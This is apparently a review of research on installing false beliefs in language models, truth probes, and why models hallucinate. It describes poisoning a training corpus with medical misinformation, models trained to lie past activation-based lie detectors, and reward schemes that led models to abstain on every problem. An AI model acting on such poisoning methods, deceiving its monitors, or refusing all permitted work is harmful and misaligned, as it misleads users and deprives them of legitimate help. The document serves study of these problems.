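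### Treating the prompt as learned knowledge

SDF needs a separate training run for every set of claims, which is inconvenient for researchers who want to test how a model behaves under many different beliefs. More recently, Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to replace these runs with a single one that trains a model to accept whatever appears in one particular place.

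Researchers generated documents about thousands of false facts, put the relevant fact in a special tag before each document, and trained the model to predict the document given the fact. At test time, they put a new false fact in the tag and asked questions that depended on it. They counted a success only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the tag or prompt as its source, even in its reasoning.

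| Facts used in training | Success rate on new facts |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of facts, from 100 to 10,000, added about ten percentage points. These tests used Qwen3-8B, a small model, as the base, and the new facts came from the same generator as the training facts. The trend was similar on false facts from two public datasets, but the rates were lower.

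Part of the rise occurs because the model stops mentioning where it got the fact. In a smaller test, the original model went along with the fact in 30% of cases but did so without citing the prompt in only 8%. The low starting figure therefore makes the original model seem to have rejected the facts more often than it did, though it still didn't go along with them in most cases.

The trained model was also more likely to back down than a model given ordinary SDF on the same fact when a user insisted that authoritative sources said otherwise. It did worst on events after the cutoff, which it tended to attribute to the prompt. A method for reading words from its intermediate activations found few signs that it registered the tagged facts as false. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded a further version for not mentioning the prompt. They are right to be cautious about that version, since the reward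 could have taught it not to mention the prompt rather than to believe the facts.

The tag resembles Krasheninnikov and colleagues' reliable source, because the documents after it always agreed with the fact inside it. Here the learned trust was much stronger and did not depend on whether the fact was true. The new method had one advantage over ordinary SDF. It preserved most of the model's ability to tell real entities from fictional ones when asked, which ordinary SDF damaged.

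### Editing the weights directly

Knowledge editing instead tries to find which weights store a fact and change only those weights. Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced two influential methods, ROME in 2022 and MEMIT soon afterwards.

ROME treats a matrix inside the model as a kind of lookup table. Call the matrix $W$. When the model processes the name of a subject, such as Canada, it produces a list of numbers $k$, the key. Multiplying by the matrix gives another list, $Wk$, the value, which influences what the model outputs about the subject. To replace the value with a new one, $v^*$, the simplest change is

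$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,k^\top}{k^\top k}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v^*$. Keys at right angles to $k$ keep their old values, but keys similar to $k$ get partly altered ones, so an edit can also affect related subjects. ROME uses a weighted version of this formula to disturb other facts less. MEMIT spreads thousands of edits over several layers, and AlphaEdit, a newer method, restricts the change to directions that leave a sample of other knowledge untouched.

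Deciding what else should change along with the fact is harder. In March 2025, Mark Carney succeeded Justin Trudeau as prime minister of Canada. A developer might edit a model trained on text from 2024 so that its output gives Carney as the prime minister.

| Question | Answer before the edit | Right answer in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is prime minister of Canada? | Justin Trudeau | Mark Carney |
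| Who was the previous prime minister? | Stephen Harper | Justin Trudeau |
| What office does Mark Carney hold? | None | Prime minister |
| Is Justin Trudeau in office? | Yes | No |

The edit targets only the first row. The third question starts from Carney rather than Canada, so it uses a different key. Even ordinary training on "A is B" often fails to teach a model that "B is A". The model might therefore name Carney as prime minister and Harper as his predecessor. Two benchmarks from 2023, MQuAKE and RippleEdits, tested for such failures. Models edited with the methods of the time did badly on related questions even when they got the edited fact right.

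The edit is also ambiguous, because replacing "Trudeau" with "Carney" looks the same whether it corrects a mistake or records a change. Carney's predecessor would be Harper if the training text had been wrong and Trudeau had never held office, but Trudeau if he had resigned. A developer has to specify which is meant, and can do so with SDF by describing Trudeau's resignation and Carney's swearing-in in the invented background and the documents. Slocum and colleagues mention a similar problem with their false law of gravity, which leaves open whether the Earth's year has a different length.

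They also tested AlphaEdit, which they regarded as the state of the art in 2025. They split each background story into single-sentence claims and rewrote them in the form the method requires. It did poorly on all their tests, often installing one aspect of a story without the rest, and adding more rewrites of each claim didn't consistently help. Short claims such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" lost their connection to the story, while longer ones made the key, the internal representation the edit is tied to, less precise. Editing was designed to change single isolated facts, and installing a whole story is harder. But a change of government is more like one of these stories than like an isolated fact.

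### Continued pretraining and planted falsehoods

To update many facts at once, a developer can resume pretraining on newer text, but new text contains errors too. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) tested what happens when a model is trained on competing true and false versions of the same facts. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on text about 52 well-established facts. In the false versions, for example, Marseille was the capital of France and the First World War ended in 1922.

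| Share of the text that was false | Answers giving the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

When half the text was false, the models gave the false version in at most about a third of their answers. Unlike the models trained on Krestnikov's even mixtures, these had already learned most of the right answers in their original pretraining. This earlier training slowed the shift to false answers but didn't prevent it. With entirely false text, the shift was visible after about 100,000 tokens. As the share of false text grew, the models moved from the true answer to the false one without becoming noticeably more undecided.

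Concrete, common facts shifted more than specialised ones, which seems at odds with the resistance to egregious claims in the SDF experiments. A possible reason is that an inverse cube law conflicts with much of physics, while calling Marseille the capital of France mostly conflicts with other statements about the capital.

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a far smaller dose in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, the best-known study of falsehoods planted in a large corpus. They replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a popular training dataset, with medical misinformation. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* gives the dose as one million tokens out of 100 billion, in 2,000 articles. Harmful completions rose by 4.8%, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review. That is a modest effect from a small dose, but the corrupted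 models scored as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks.

The 0.001% of false text that had an effect in Alber and colleagues' study was a share of the whole corpus, whereas the 10% that had so little effect in Churina and colleagues' experiment was a share of the passages about the same facts. False text that makes up a tiny part of a corpus can still be a large part of what the corpus contains about one obscure treatment.

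Another reason benchmarks can miss planted falsehoods is that narrow training can lower scores whether the claims are true or false. Tian and Rizoiu tested a model with 9 billion weights on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, before and after training it on false capitals. Its accuracy fell by 4.39 points. The accuracy of a copy trained on true capitals fell almost as much, and the two copies ended only 0.31 points apart. Nearly all of the drop came from the narrow extra training, so installing a correction this way would also lower accuracy.

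They also used real misinformation about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. After training on 100 passages from such posts, the models generated claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183, so a check for that number would have missed the other eight.

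In another test, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately. Passages with the correct number, 24, but the wording "arrests for arson" led to false claims about arrests in 58.3% of answers. Passages with the number 183 and accurate wording about charges led to no such claims.

### Does a correction repair the damage?

Training on other text is not enough to remove a planted claim. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments with capital cities, 2,048 further updates on text that left out the affected countries raised the number of false answers from 121 to 146 out of 165.

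Training on the true capitals restored the right answers to direct questions, but not always the ability to use them. In that experiment, false statements had originally replaced the true ones. After the correction, the model picked the right card in only 10.8% of guessing games, slightly below the 12.5% expected by chance. A copy that had never seen the falsehoods scored 88.4% after the same corrective training.

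Only 25 of the corrected model's 825 games ended with a false capital, so it had not simply kept the false answers. It answered yes to about half the game's questions whether or not yes was right, so its answers carried almost no information. A developer who asked it only for the capital of France would have missed this problem. When the original training had mixed false statements with true ones instead of replacing the true ones, game accuracy fell from 88.8% before the correction to 82.7% after it. The more severe result comes from three runs on a single model, and Tian and Rizoiu don't yet know which features of the training caused it.

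## Do a model's internal states separate true statements from false ones?

A truth probe is a classifier used to test whether the activations a model computes while processing a sentence differ consistently between true and false statements. If they do, a researcher could use them to judge a claim without relying on the model's answer.

### How to build a truth probe

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each layer gives every token a list of 4,096 activations. Building a probe usually takes four steps:

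1. Collect statements whose truth nobody disputes, about half of them false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Peru".
2. Run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually for the final full stop. A token's activations can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so only the end of the sentence can reflect all of it.
3. Fit a linear classifier to the recorded activations, leaving the model itself unchanged.
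4. Test the classifier on other topics, since a probe that works only on cities may have learned something about cities.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, calculate the probability that a statement is true as

$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the statement's list of activations and $\mu$ is the average list over the training statements. Training sets the list $w$, known as the truth direction. A simpler method subtracts the average activations of the false statements from the average of the true ones.

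Suppose a model had only two activations per token. The numbers below are invented.

| Statement | Activations | Score | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (3, 2) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Lima is in Peru | (5, 4) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Paris is in Peru | (1, 4) | −2 | 0.12 |
| Lima is in France | (3, 6) | −2 | 0.12 |
| Gold is a metal (new topic) | (6, 5) | 2 | 0.88 |
| Gold is a gas (new topic) | (4, 6) | −1 | 0.27 |

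The true city statements average (4, 3) and the false ones (2, 5), so $\mu$ is (3, 4), and half the difference between the two averages gives $w = (1, -1)$. Neither activation can separate true from false by itself, because the first is 3 for both "Paris is in France" and "Lima is in France", and the second is 4 for both statements about Peru. Combining them classifies all four statements correctly, and in this example it also gives the right answer for gold.

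Researchers often report a probe's AUROC, the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 means perfect ranking, and 0 means the ranking is exactly backwards.

### Early results and the trouble with "not"

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes of this kind in 2023, using about 6,000 statements on six topics. They trained the probes on five topics and tested them on the sixth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probes for a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and got accuracies from 69% to 97%, depending on the topic and layer. They then tested negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes trained without negations were right only 37% to 41% of the time on negated scientific facts. Adding the original scientific facts and some negated statements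 about companies to the training data raised accuracy to between 53% and 60%.

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues trained probes without true-or-false labels. Their method takes a statement and its negation and looks for a probe whose two outputs add up to 1 and are far from 0.5. Accuracy was often above 80% and slightly better than the models' own answers, which suggested that a model could represent the right answer internally while giving the wrong one. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method, accuracy never rose above 57%, because most of the probes had learned which sentence contained "not". The two results don't directly conflict, since Levinstein and Herrmann used short, plain sentences, while Burns and colleagues mostly used longer texts such as film reviews.

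Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) had more success by including negations in the training data. Their probes, trained on statements about cities and the negations of those statements, correctly classified 96% of negated statements about Spanish vocabulary in one Llama 2 model and 99% in another. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a classifier given only the wording scored 50% on the same test. But the probes trained on "larger than" comparisons correctly classified only 7% of "smaller than" comparisons in one model and 55% in the other.

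In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained the failures on negated statements with two directions instead of one. A general direction separates true statements from false ones, whether affirmative or negated. A polarity direction also separates them, but its results are reversed for negated statements.

| Statement | Truth | General direction | Polarity direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | + | + |
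| Paris is in Peru | False | − | − |
| Paris is not in Peru | True | + | − |
| Paris is not in France | False | − | + |

The two directions agree in the first two rows, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements could rely on either. If it relies on polarity, it will misclassify both negated statements.

Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of an assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B and found that how well probes separate true from false statements depends on the layer. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative statements were almost perfect on other affirmative statements, but on negated ones they almost always ranked false statements above true ones (AUROC near 0). By the middle layers they worked on both. The polarity direction was stronger in early layers and the general direction in later ones. The two were about equal at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues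 had studied, so their two-direction account probably describes one stage of processing. When a statement required arithmetic or counting, probes could detect its truth only in later layers, and they generalized less well as the number of steps grew.

### How much of truth fits in one direction?

In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) compared 14 small models on 250 pairs of statements that differed only in the final answer, covering facts such as people's native languages and the makers of products. For each model, Vicidomini found the main direction in which the activations of the true and false versions differed, and compared its AUROC with that of an ordinary linear probe trained on labels. The table shows eight of the models.

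| Model | Facts the model could complete | Main direction | Linear probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 28% | 0.705 | 0.762 | 0.057 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36% | 0.690 | 0.831 | 0.141 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42% | 0.785 | 0.903 | 0.118 |
| Granite-1B | 26% | 0.662 | 0.806 | 0.144 |
| Granite-3B | 34% | 0.682 | 0.832 | 0.150 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 36% | 0.777 | 0.875 | 0.098 |
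| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 34% | 0.876 | 0.883 | 0.007 |

The gap shows that the direction in which true and false statements differ most isn't always the one that separates them best. Vicidomini interprets it as truth information that doesn't fit in one direction, but the linear probe's $w$ is also a single direction. On a mixture of these facts and TruthfulQA questions, the main direction of Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to 0.638, while the linear probe still reached 0.841.

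Vicidomini also argues that within each family of models, the gap shrinks as the model knows more. The Llama models fit this, but the gap grows slightly between the two smallest Qwen models and between the Granite models. The Gemma model that completed fewer facts also has a much smaller gap than the other. Most of these changes are close to the sampling error of about 0.02 on each score.

The signal seems to depend on what a model knows. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the main direction scored 0.938 on 45 common facts that the model could complete, but 0.792 on the 250 pairs, which came from a collection where it could complete only about a third of the items. All 14 models have fewer than four billion weights, so the results may differ for larger models.

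### Why predicting text could produce a truth signal

Pretraining never compares a sentence with the world, so it isn't obvious why a model should represent truth at all. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that keeping track of truth might help a model predict the next token, just as an investor who cares only about profit still needs accurate beliefs about companies to make money. They therefore reject Shanahan's conclusion that a model's internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth.

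In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) worked out one way a model's internal states could come to separate true statements from false ones. They assume that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a claim that the Earth is flat is more likely after a claim that the moon landing was a hoax.

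This resembles the persona account of Nitish Joshi and colleagues (2024), in which models learn to imitate different kinds of author, some more truthful than others. A model could recognise each kind by its style, since an encyclopedia entry reads differently from a casual social media post. It could then favour true continuations after formal prose without assessing any particular statement. Ravfogel and colleagues built a toy world with no stylistic cues to test whether a truth signal could still arise.

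Each text in this world consists of two subject-attribute pairs, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability $\rho$, both attributes are correct. Otherwise the experimenters pick both at random, which might give "France, Oslo, Churchill, Peruvian". The first pair therefore indicates whether the second is correct.

The table compares the loss on the final attribute for a model that has memorised the correct attributes, with and without using the first pair as a clue. The number of possible attributes, $A$, is very large.

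| Text | Loss without the clue | Loss with the clue | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | $-\log \rho$ | 0 | $-\log \rho$ |
| False | $\log A - \log(1-\rho)$ | $\log A$ | $-\log(1-\rho)$ |

The average saving is

$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log\rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$$

The average reduction in loss is largest, at about 0.693, when half the texts are true. When 99% are true, the average is only 0.056, but the reduction on each false text is 4.6, because a model that ignored the clue would confidently predict the wrong attribute. Training lowers the loss, so it rewards a model for representing whether the text is true.

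In the main experiment, 99% of the texts were true and the model had a single layer. It learned in two phases. Within 1,000 training steps, it had memorised the facts and predicted the correct attribute even in false texts. A probe began to separate true texts from false ones only after about 7,500 steps. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the memorised attribute after a false first pair. The signal appeared later when 99.9% of the texts were true. It did not appear when all of them were true, because the clue is then useless.

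A simplified version shows how the model can compute the signal. The model combines the attribute it has stored for a subject with the one in the text. If they match, much of the result cancels out, leaving smaller numbers than a mismatch would. The model then rescales everything to a standard size, which magnifies its prediction for the next attribute more after a match than after a mismatch.

Several checks with real language support parts of this account:

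- **Small models trained on sentences.** The researchers paired true sentences with true ones and false with false. The models again memorised first and separated true from false later.
- **Llama 3 8B.** Two false sentences placed before a statement made the correct ending more than four times less likely than true sentences did. Shifting the activations toward the average for true statements generally made the correct ending more likely again, so the direction affects the model's output.
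- **Pythia-6.9B.** This open model has saved versions from throughout its pretraining. After 1,000 steps it could complete fewer than 1% of the test statements, and a probe for whether the preceding sentences were true did no better than chance. After 20,000 steps it completed 66% and the AUROC was 0.75. By the end these had reached 88% and 0.83.

In Pythia, memorisation and the truth signal grew together for much of training, and the researchers found no evidence that rescaling produced the signal. The toy model shows why such a signal could be useful, but larger models may compute it differently.

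The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In almost 3,000 news articles, pairs of events labelled "certain-false" occurred about twice as often as chance would predict. But this kind of label describes whether an event happened according to the text, so an article that correctly reports that a strike did not happen could contain a "false" event but no false claim.

### Truth, or what the corpus treats as true?

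In the toy world, the "true" attribute is the one that appears most often with a subject. If most documents about the invented Arden Bridge gave the wrong year, the same process would classify that year as "true".

A truth probe could learn to detect "commonly believed" or "accepted by the scientific community" instead of "true" and still do very well on the test, which is close to Levinstein and Herrmann's main objection to such probes. Researchers can train probes only on statements they can label with confidence, and those are mostly statements that textbooks and scientists also accept. Training without labels, as Burns and colleagues do, doesn't solve this. People who believe a statement usually reject its negation, so a probe for common belief could also satisfy the conditions they set. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) concedes that truth probes probably capture the overlap between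 widely accepted beliefs and objective truth.

The probe trained on statements about cities also separates true from false statements about Spanish vocabulary, which is good evidence that probes don't only recognise wording. The probe could still be detecting what people agree on rather than what is true, because people agree about vocabulary as well as geography.

Another reply is that models use the signal, as the Llama experiment suggests. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for a belief-like representation: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. But a signal for consensus would also be useful, perhaps more so, because the model's task is to predict what people write.

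*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) comes closer to separating truth from belief. It trained a probe to distinguish claims that people believed in a past era from other false claims, and its direction was almost at right angles to the truth direction, so the truth probe doesn't seem to detect whether people once believed something. The truth probe could still be detecting present consensus rather than truth, since modern texts describe many of those old beliefs as mistakes.

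A probe's output may also depend on the answer the model is currently giving. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe at the start of a conversation with Qwen2.5-7B and left it unchanged. As the conversation continued, the probe's output changed with the answer the model kept, although the facts stayed the same. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what their written reasoning indicated they believed. The detectors based on activations did much worse on these models than on models only told to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

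To separate truth from consensus, an experiment would need claims that most of the training text gets wrong. The text would also have to contain evidence against them, which rules out claims that scientists refute only after training ends. An experimenter could invent suitable cases. For example, most documents could say that a fictional Arden Bridge opened in 1934, while a few contained evidence for 1931, such as a report of the opening ceremony. After training a model on hundreds of such cases, the experimenter would fit a probe to undisputed facts and apply it to both dates. A probe that favoured 1934 would be tracking repetition, while one that favoured 1931 would be tracking what the evidence supports, which is as close to truth as a model can get from text alone.

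When all the new training text supports the same claim, probe ratings seem to match the text rather than the facts. In work by Slocum and colleagues, probes mostly rated implanted falsehoods as true.

### Claims the model has never met

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested probes on claims that no model could have learned because they contained invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They used 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion weights. Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified these claims as true or false, even with an added statistical step that allowed the result "neither".

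Probes trained on all three categories did much better. The best one used separate directions for "true", "false" and "neither", and its "true" and "false" directions were not exact opposites. A low truth score therefore does not necessarily mean that a model has evidence against a claim. A score of 0.5 on an ordinary two-way probe is also ambiguous, because either the model or the probe could lack the necessary information.

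The three-way result might partly reflect how unfamiliar the names are. A probe could classify a statement about "Staakess" correctly by detecting the unfamiliar name, without detecting a lack of evidence. A harder case is a new claim about familiar things, such as a company appointing one of its own executives as chief executive after the model's training ended. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest using claims from after a model's training period as more natural examples.

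Even a perfect probe could not detect whether that appointment had happened. The choice came too late to affect the weights, so the activations for any sentence about the appointment would be the same whichever executive the board chose. The probe could do better than chance only if the training text contained clues, such as one candidate already being deputy chief executive.

For a claim like this, an internal signal could at most estimate how plausible the claim is, and perhaps indicate that the model has no evidence either way. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest a way to test such estimates. The experimenter describes an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, then probes the statement "The ball drawn is purple". A well-calibrated probe should give the statement a probability of 0.4, whichever ball is drawn.

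## Why do models give confident answers when they do not know?

A model asked about the ball from the urn could answer that there is a 40% chance it is purple. It could also say "I don't know" when asked for a birthday that its training text never mentioned, but models often name a date instead. Kalai and colleagues explain in their *Nature* paper of April 2026 that pretraining makes such errors unavoidable in a base model, and that the usual tests then reward developers for leaving them in.

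### Writing valid text and judging it

The first part of the argument holds even if every sentence in the training text is true. It compares generating valid text with judging whether a given text is valid, which looks easier. The argument divides all plausible texts into a set $V$ of valid texts, including "I don't know", and a set $E$ of texts that contain an error. Half the items in the judging task come from the training text, so they are valid, and the other half are picked at random from $E$.

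Any language model can take this test without extra training. It classifies a text as valid if it gives the text a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of erroneous texts, and as an error otherwise. The theorem links its mistakes on the test to the mistakes in the text it generates:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

- $\text{err}$ is the probability that a text generated by the model contains an error.
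- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test items that the model misclassifies.
- $|V|/|E|$ is the number of valid texts divided by the number of erroneous ones. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- $\delta$ measures a kind of miscalibration. Take all the texts that the model classifies as valid. Their share of the model's own output may differ from their share of the training text, and $\delta$ is the size of that difference.

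The model can fail the test in two ways. One is to classify an erroneous text as valid, which means the model would generate that text with a probability above $1/|E|$. That text makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to $\text{err}$ as to $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$.

It may instead classify valid texts as errors. Suppose it does this to 30% of the training text, which is 15% of the test. If $\delta$ is zero, 30% of the model's own output must also fall below the threshold. Valid texts can account for only a little of that 30%, because there are at most $|V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest consists of errors.

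### One birthday, then a million

Suppose the training text always gives a date when it discusses someone's birthday, but never discusses one particular person's. Ignoring leap years, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". A model with no information about this birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365.

This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as an error. It misclassifies only the true date, but does so every time that date comes up, which makes $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so $\delta$ is 0. The theorem gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or 99.45%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.73%.

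A more capable model would be no better at guessing a birthday that is missing from its training data. In their proof, Kalai and colleagues point out that nothing in the data depends on that birthday, so the date could just as well be drawn at random after training. The model is in the same position as one asked to name a chief executive appointed after its training cutoff.

The paper estimates how often a model will face such questions using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20% of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. If we removed a random statement, there would be a 20% chance that no remaining statement gave that person's birthday. A new statement from the same source therefore has about a 20% chance of concerning someone whose birthday the model has never seen. The model gets nearly all of these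 birthdays wrong, so its overall error rate is at least about 20%.

The share of facts that appear exactly once is the singleton rate, $sr$. With $N$ training examples and at least $|E|$ wrong answers to every question, the full result is that, with 99% probability,

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; sr - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

With $\delta = 0$, this gives a minimum of 18.0% for 100 million birthdays but only 7.7% for one million, so "at least 20%" is a rounded figure for very large corpora. The minimum can't be raised much, because the paper describes a calibrated model whose error rate is at most about 19.9% plus a small allowance for chance.

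### What the theorem leaves open

The result is more striking because it assumes error-free text, and false text would normally add further errors. It also assumes that the right answers follow no pattern and that questions come up as often in use as in training, and these assumptions matter more. If users ask mainly about celebrities, whose birthdays appear many times in training, the model will do better than you would expect from the singleton rate.

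Some errors have other causes. Few books and articles are mentioned only once in the training data, yet invented references have been among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Models that process text as tokens rather than single letters also miscount letters, although spelling follows rules.

The theorem also needs $\delta$ to be small, which is reasonable for a base model. If the texts above the threshold made up 70% of the training text but only 60% of the model's output, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would lower the next-token loss, and pretraining should make such an easy improvement.

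That reason for $\delta$ to stay small doesn't apply to post-training. A model that always answered "I don't know" would never be wrong about a birthday, but if the training text always gave a date, its $\delta$ would be 1 and the minimum would disappear. The theorem therefore explains why base models invent birthdays, but not why assistants still do so after developers have trained them to behave differently.

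Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with simple models that predict each word from the one before, trained on facts about films. As the share of facts seen only once (the singleton rate) rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false output rose from about 0% to about 50%. The share of false output could stay below the singleton rate because miscalibration also rose.

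They then made models deliberately overconfident by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. In language models trained further on short biographies, this reduced false output by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight set-ups. So perfect calibration to the training text isn't always desirable, because a model that concentrates on facts it has learned well will invent fewer false ones.

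### When a guess is worth making

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and a penalty of $L$ points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $c$ can expect to score $c - (1-c)L$ by answering. That is more than zero only if

$$c > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

| Penalty for an error | Answering pays above | Expected score at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
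| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

The first row shows ordinary accuracy scoring, under which even a random guess at a birthday is worth making. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. On WildBench, a response with factual errors could still score higher than "I don't know".

Two OpenAI models show how this can distort a ranking. The researchers tested them on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years Santa Anna was vice president.

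| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Net score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made more than three times as many errors. When the instructions stated that only correct answers counted, GPT-5-mini guessed too and scored slightly higher, at 21.8% against 20.2% for o4-mini. The two models had about the same knowledge and differed mainly in how readily they guessed.

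Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, which state the scoring rule in the question. To test whether this would encourage developers to reduce hallucination, they ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with and without a safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answered each question twice, then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer; otherwise, it abstained. The table shows average scores without and with the safeguard.

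| Model | Accuracy, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | Accuracy, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

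When the rule was not stated, the safeguard reduced errors but lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer judged on accuracy would have a reason to leave it out. It improved every score when the rule was stated. The gains of one or two points in the third column, where errors carried no penalty, are less directly comparable because the safeguard chose the better of the two answers there instead of abstaining.

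With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough, so stating the rule didn't make them good at predicting when they were likely to be right.

### Changing the reward

That experiment involved no training, so it shows which scores would favour a safeguard but not that scoring causes models to guess. Experiments with reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, come closer to testing whether it does.

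In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models with different rewards. One reward was +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". The other was the same except that abstaining scored 0. The table shows averages over four sets of questions, which the models answered without any documents.

| Model | Reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
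| Llama 3.1 8B | None (original model) | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| | Accuracy only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| | Three-way | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None (original model) | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| | Accuracy only | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| | Three-way | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The accuracy reward almost eliminated abstention. It raised Llama's right answers by 4.6 points and its wrong answers by 10.2 points. The three-way reward cut wrong answers by more than half in Llama and by more than three quarters in Qwen, though Qwen also gave nearly a fifth fewer right answers.

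The difference comes from the training method, which generates several responses to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average. If a group contains only "I don't know" and a wrong date, the accuracy reward gives both −1, so neither becomes more likely. The three-way reward gives "I don't know" 0 and the wrong date −1, so abstaining becomes more likely. If most of the group is correct, "I don't know" falls below the average and becomes less likely. A model can therefore learn to abstain on some questions and answer others.

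This balance is easily upset. *KARL* (2026) reports that fixed three-way rewards often led models to abstain on everything. Early in training, many groups of responses contained only errors and abstentions, and these groups all pushed the model toward abstaining before its accuracy could improve. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) gave a programming model a reward of 1 for code that passed basic tests and 0.1 for abstaining. One version ended up abstaining on all 400 problems in a coding benchmark. With these rewards, abstaining is the better choice only if the chance of success is below 10%, so either the problems were far too hard for the model or training made it abstain more than the rewards justified.

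*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining could substantially reduce errors without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) rewarded models for factual accuracy. It checked each response against retrieved documents and gave no reward if any of the content was incorrect. Models trained this way made fewer false statements and learned to abstain on short questions or acknowledge gaps in longer texts. Training a model on rewards from another language model acting as a general judge made its long texts less accurate.

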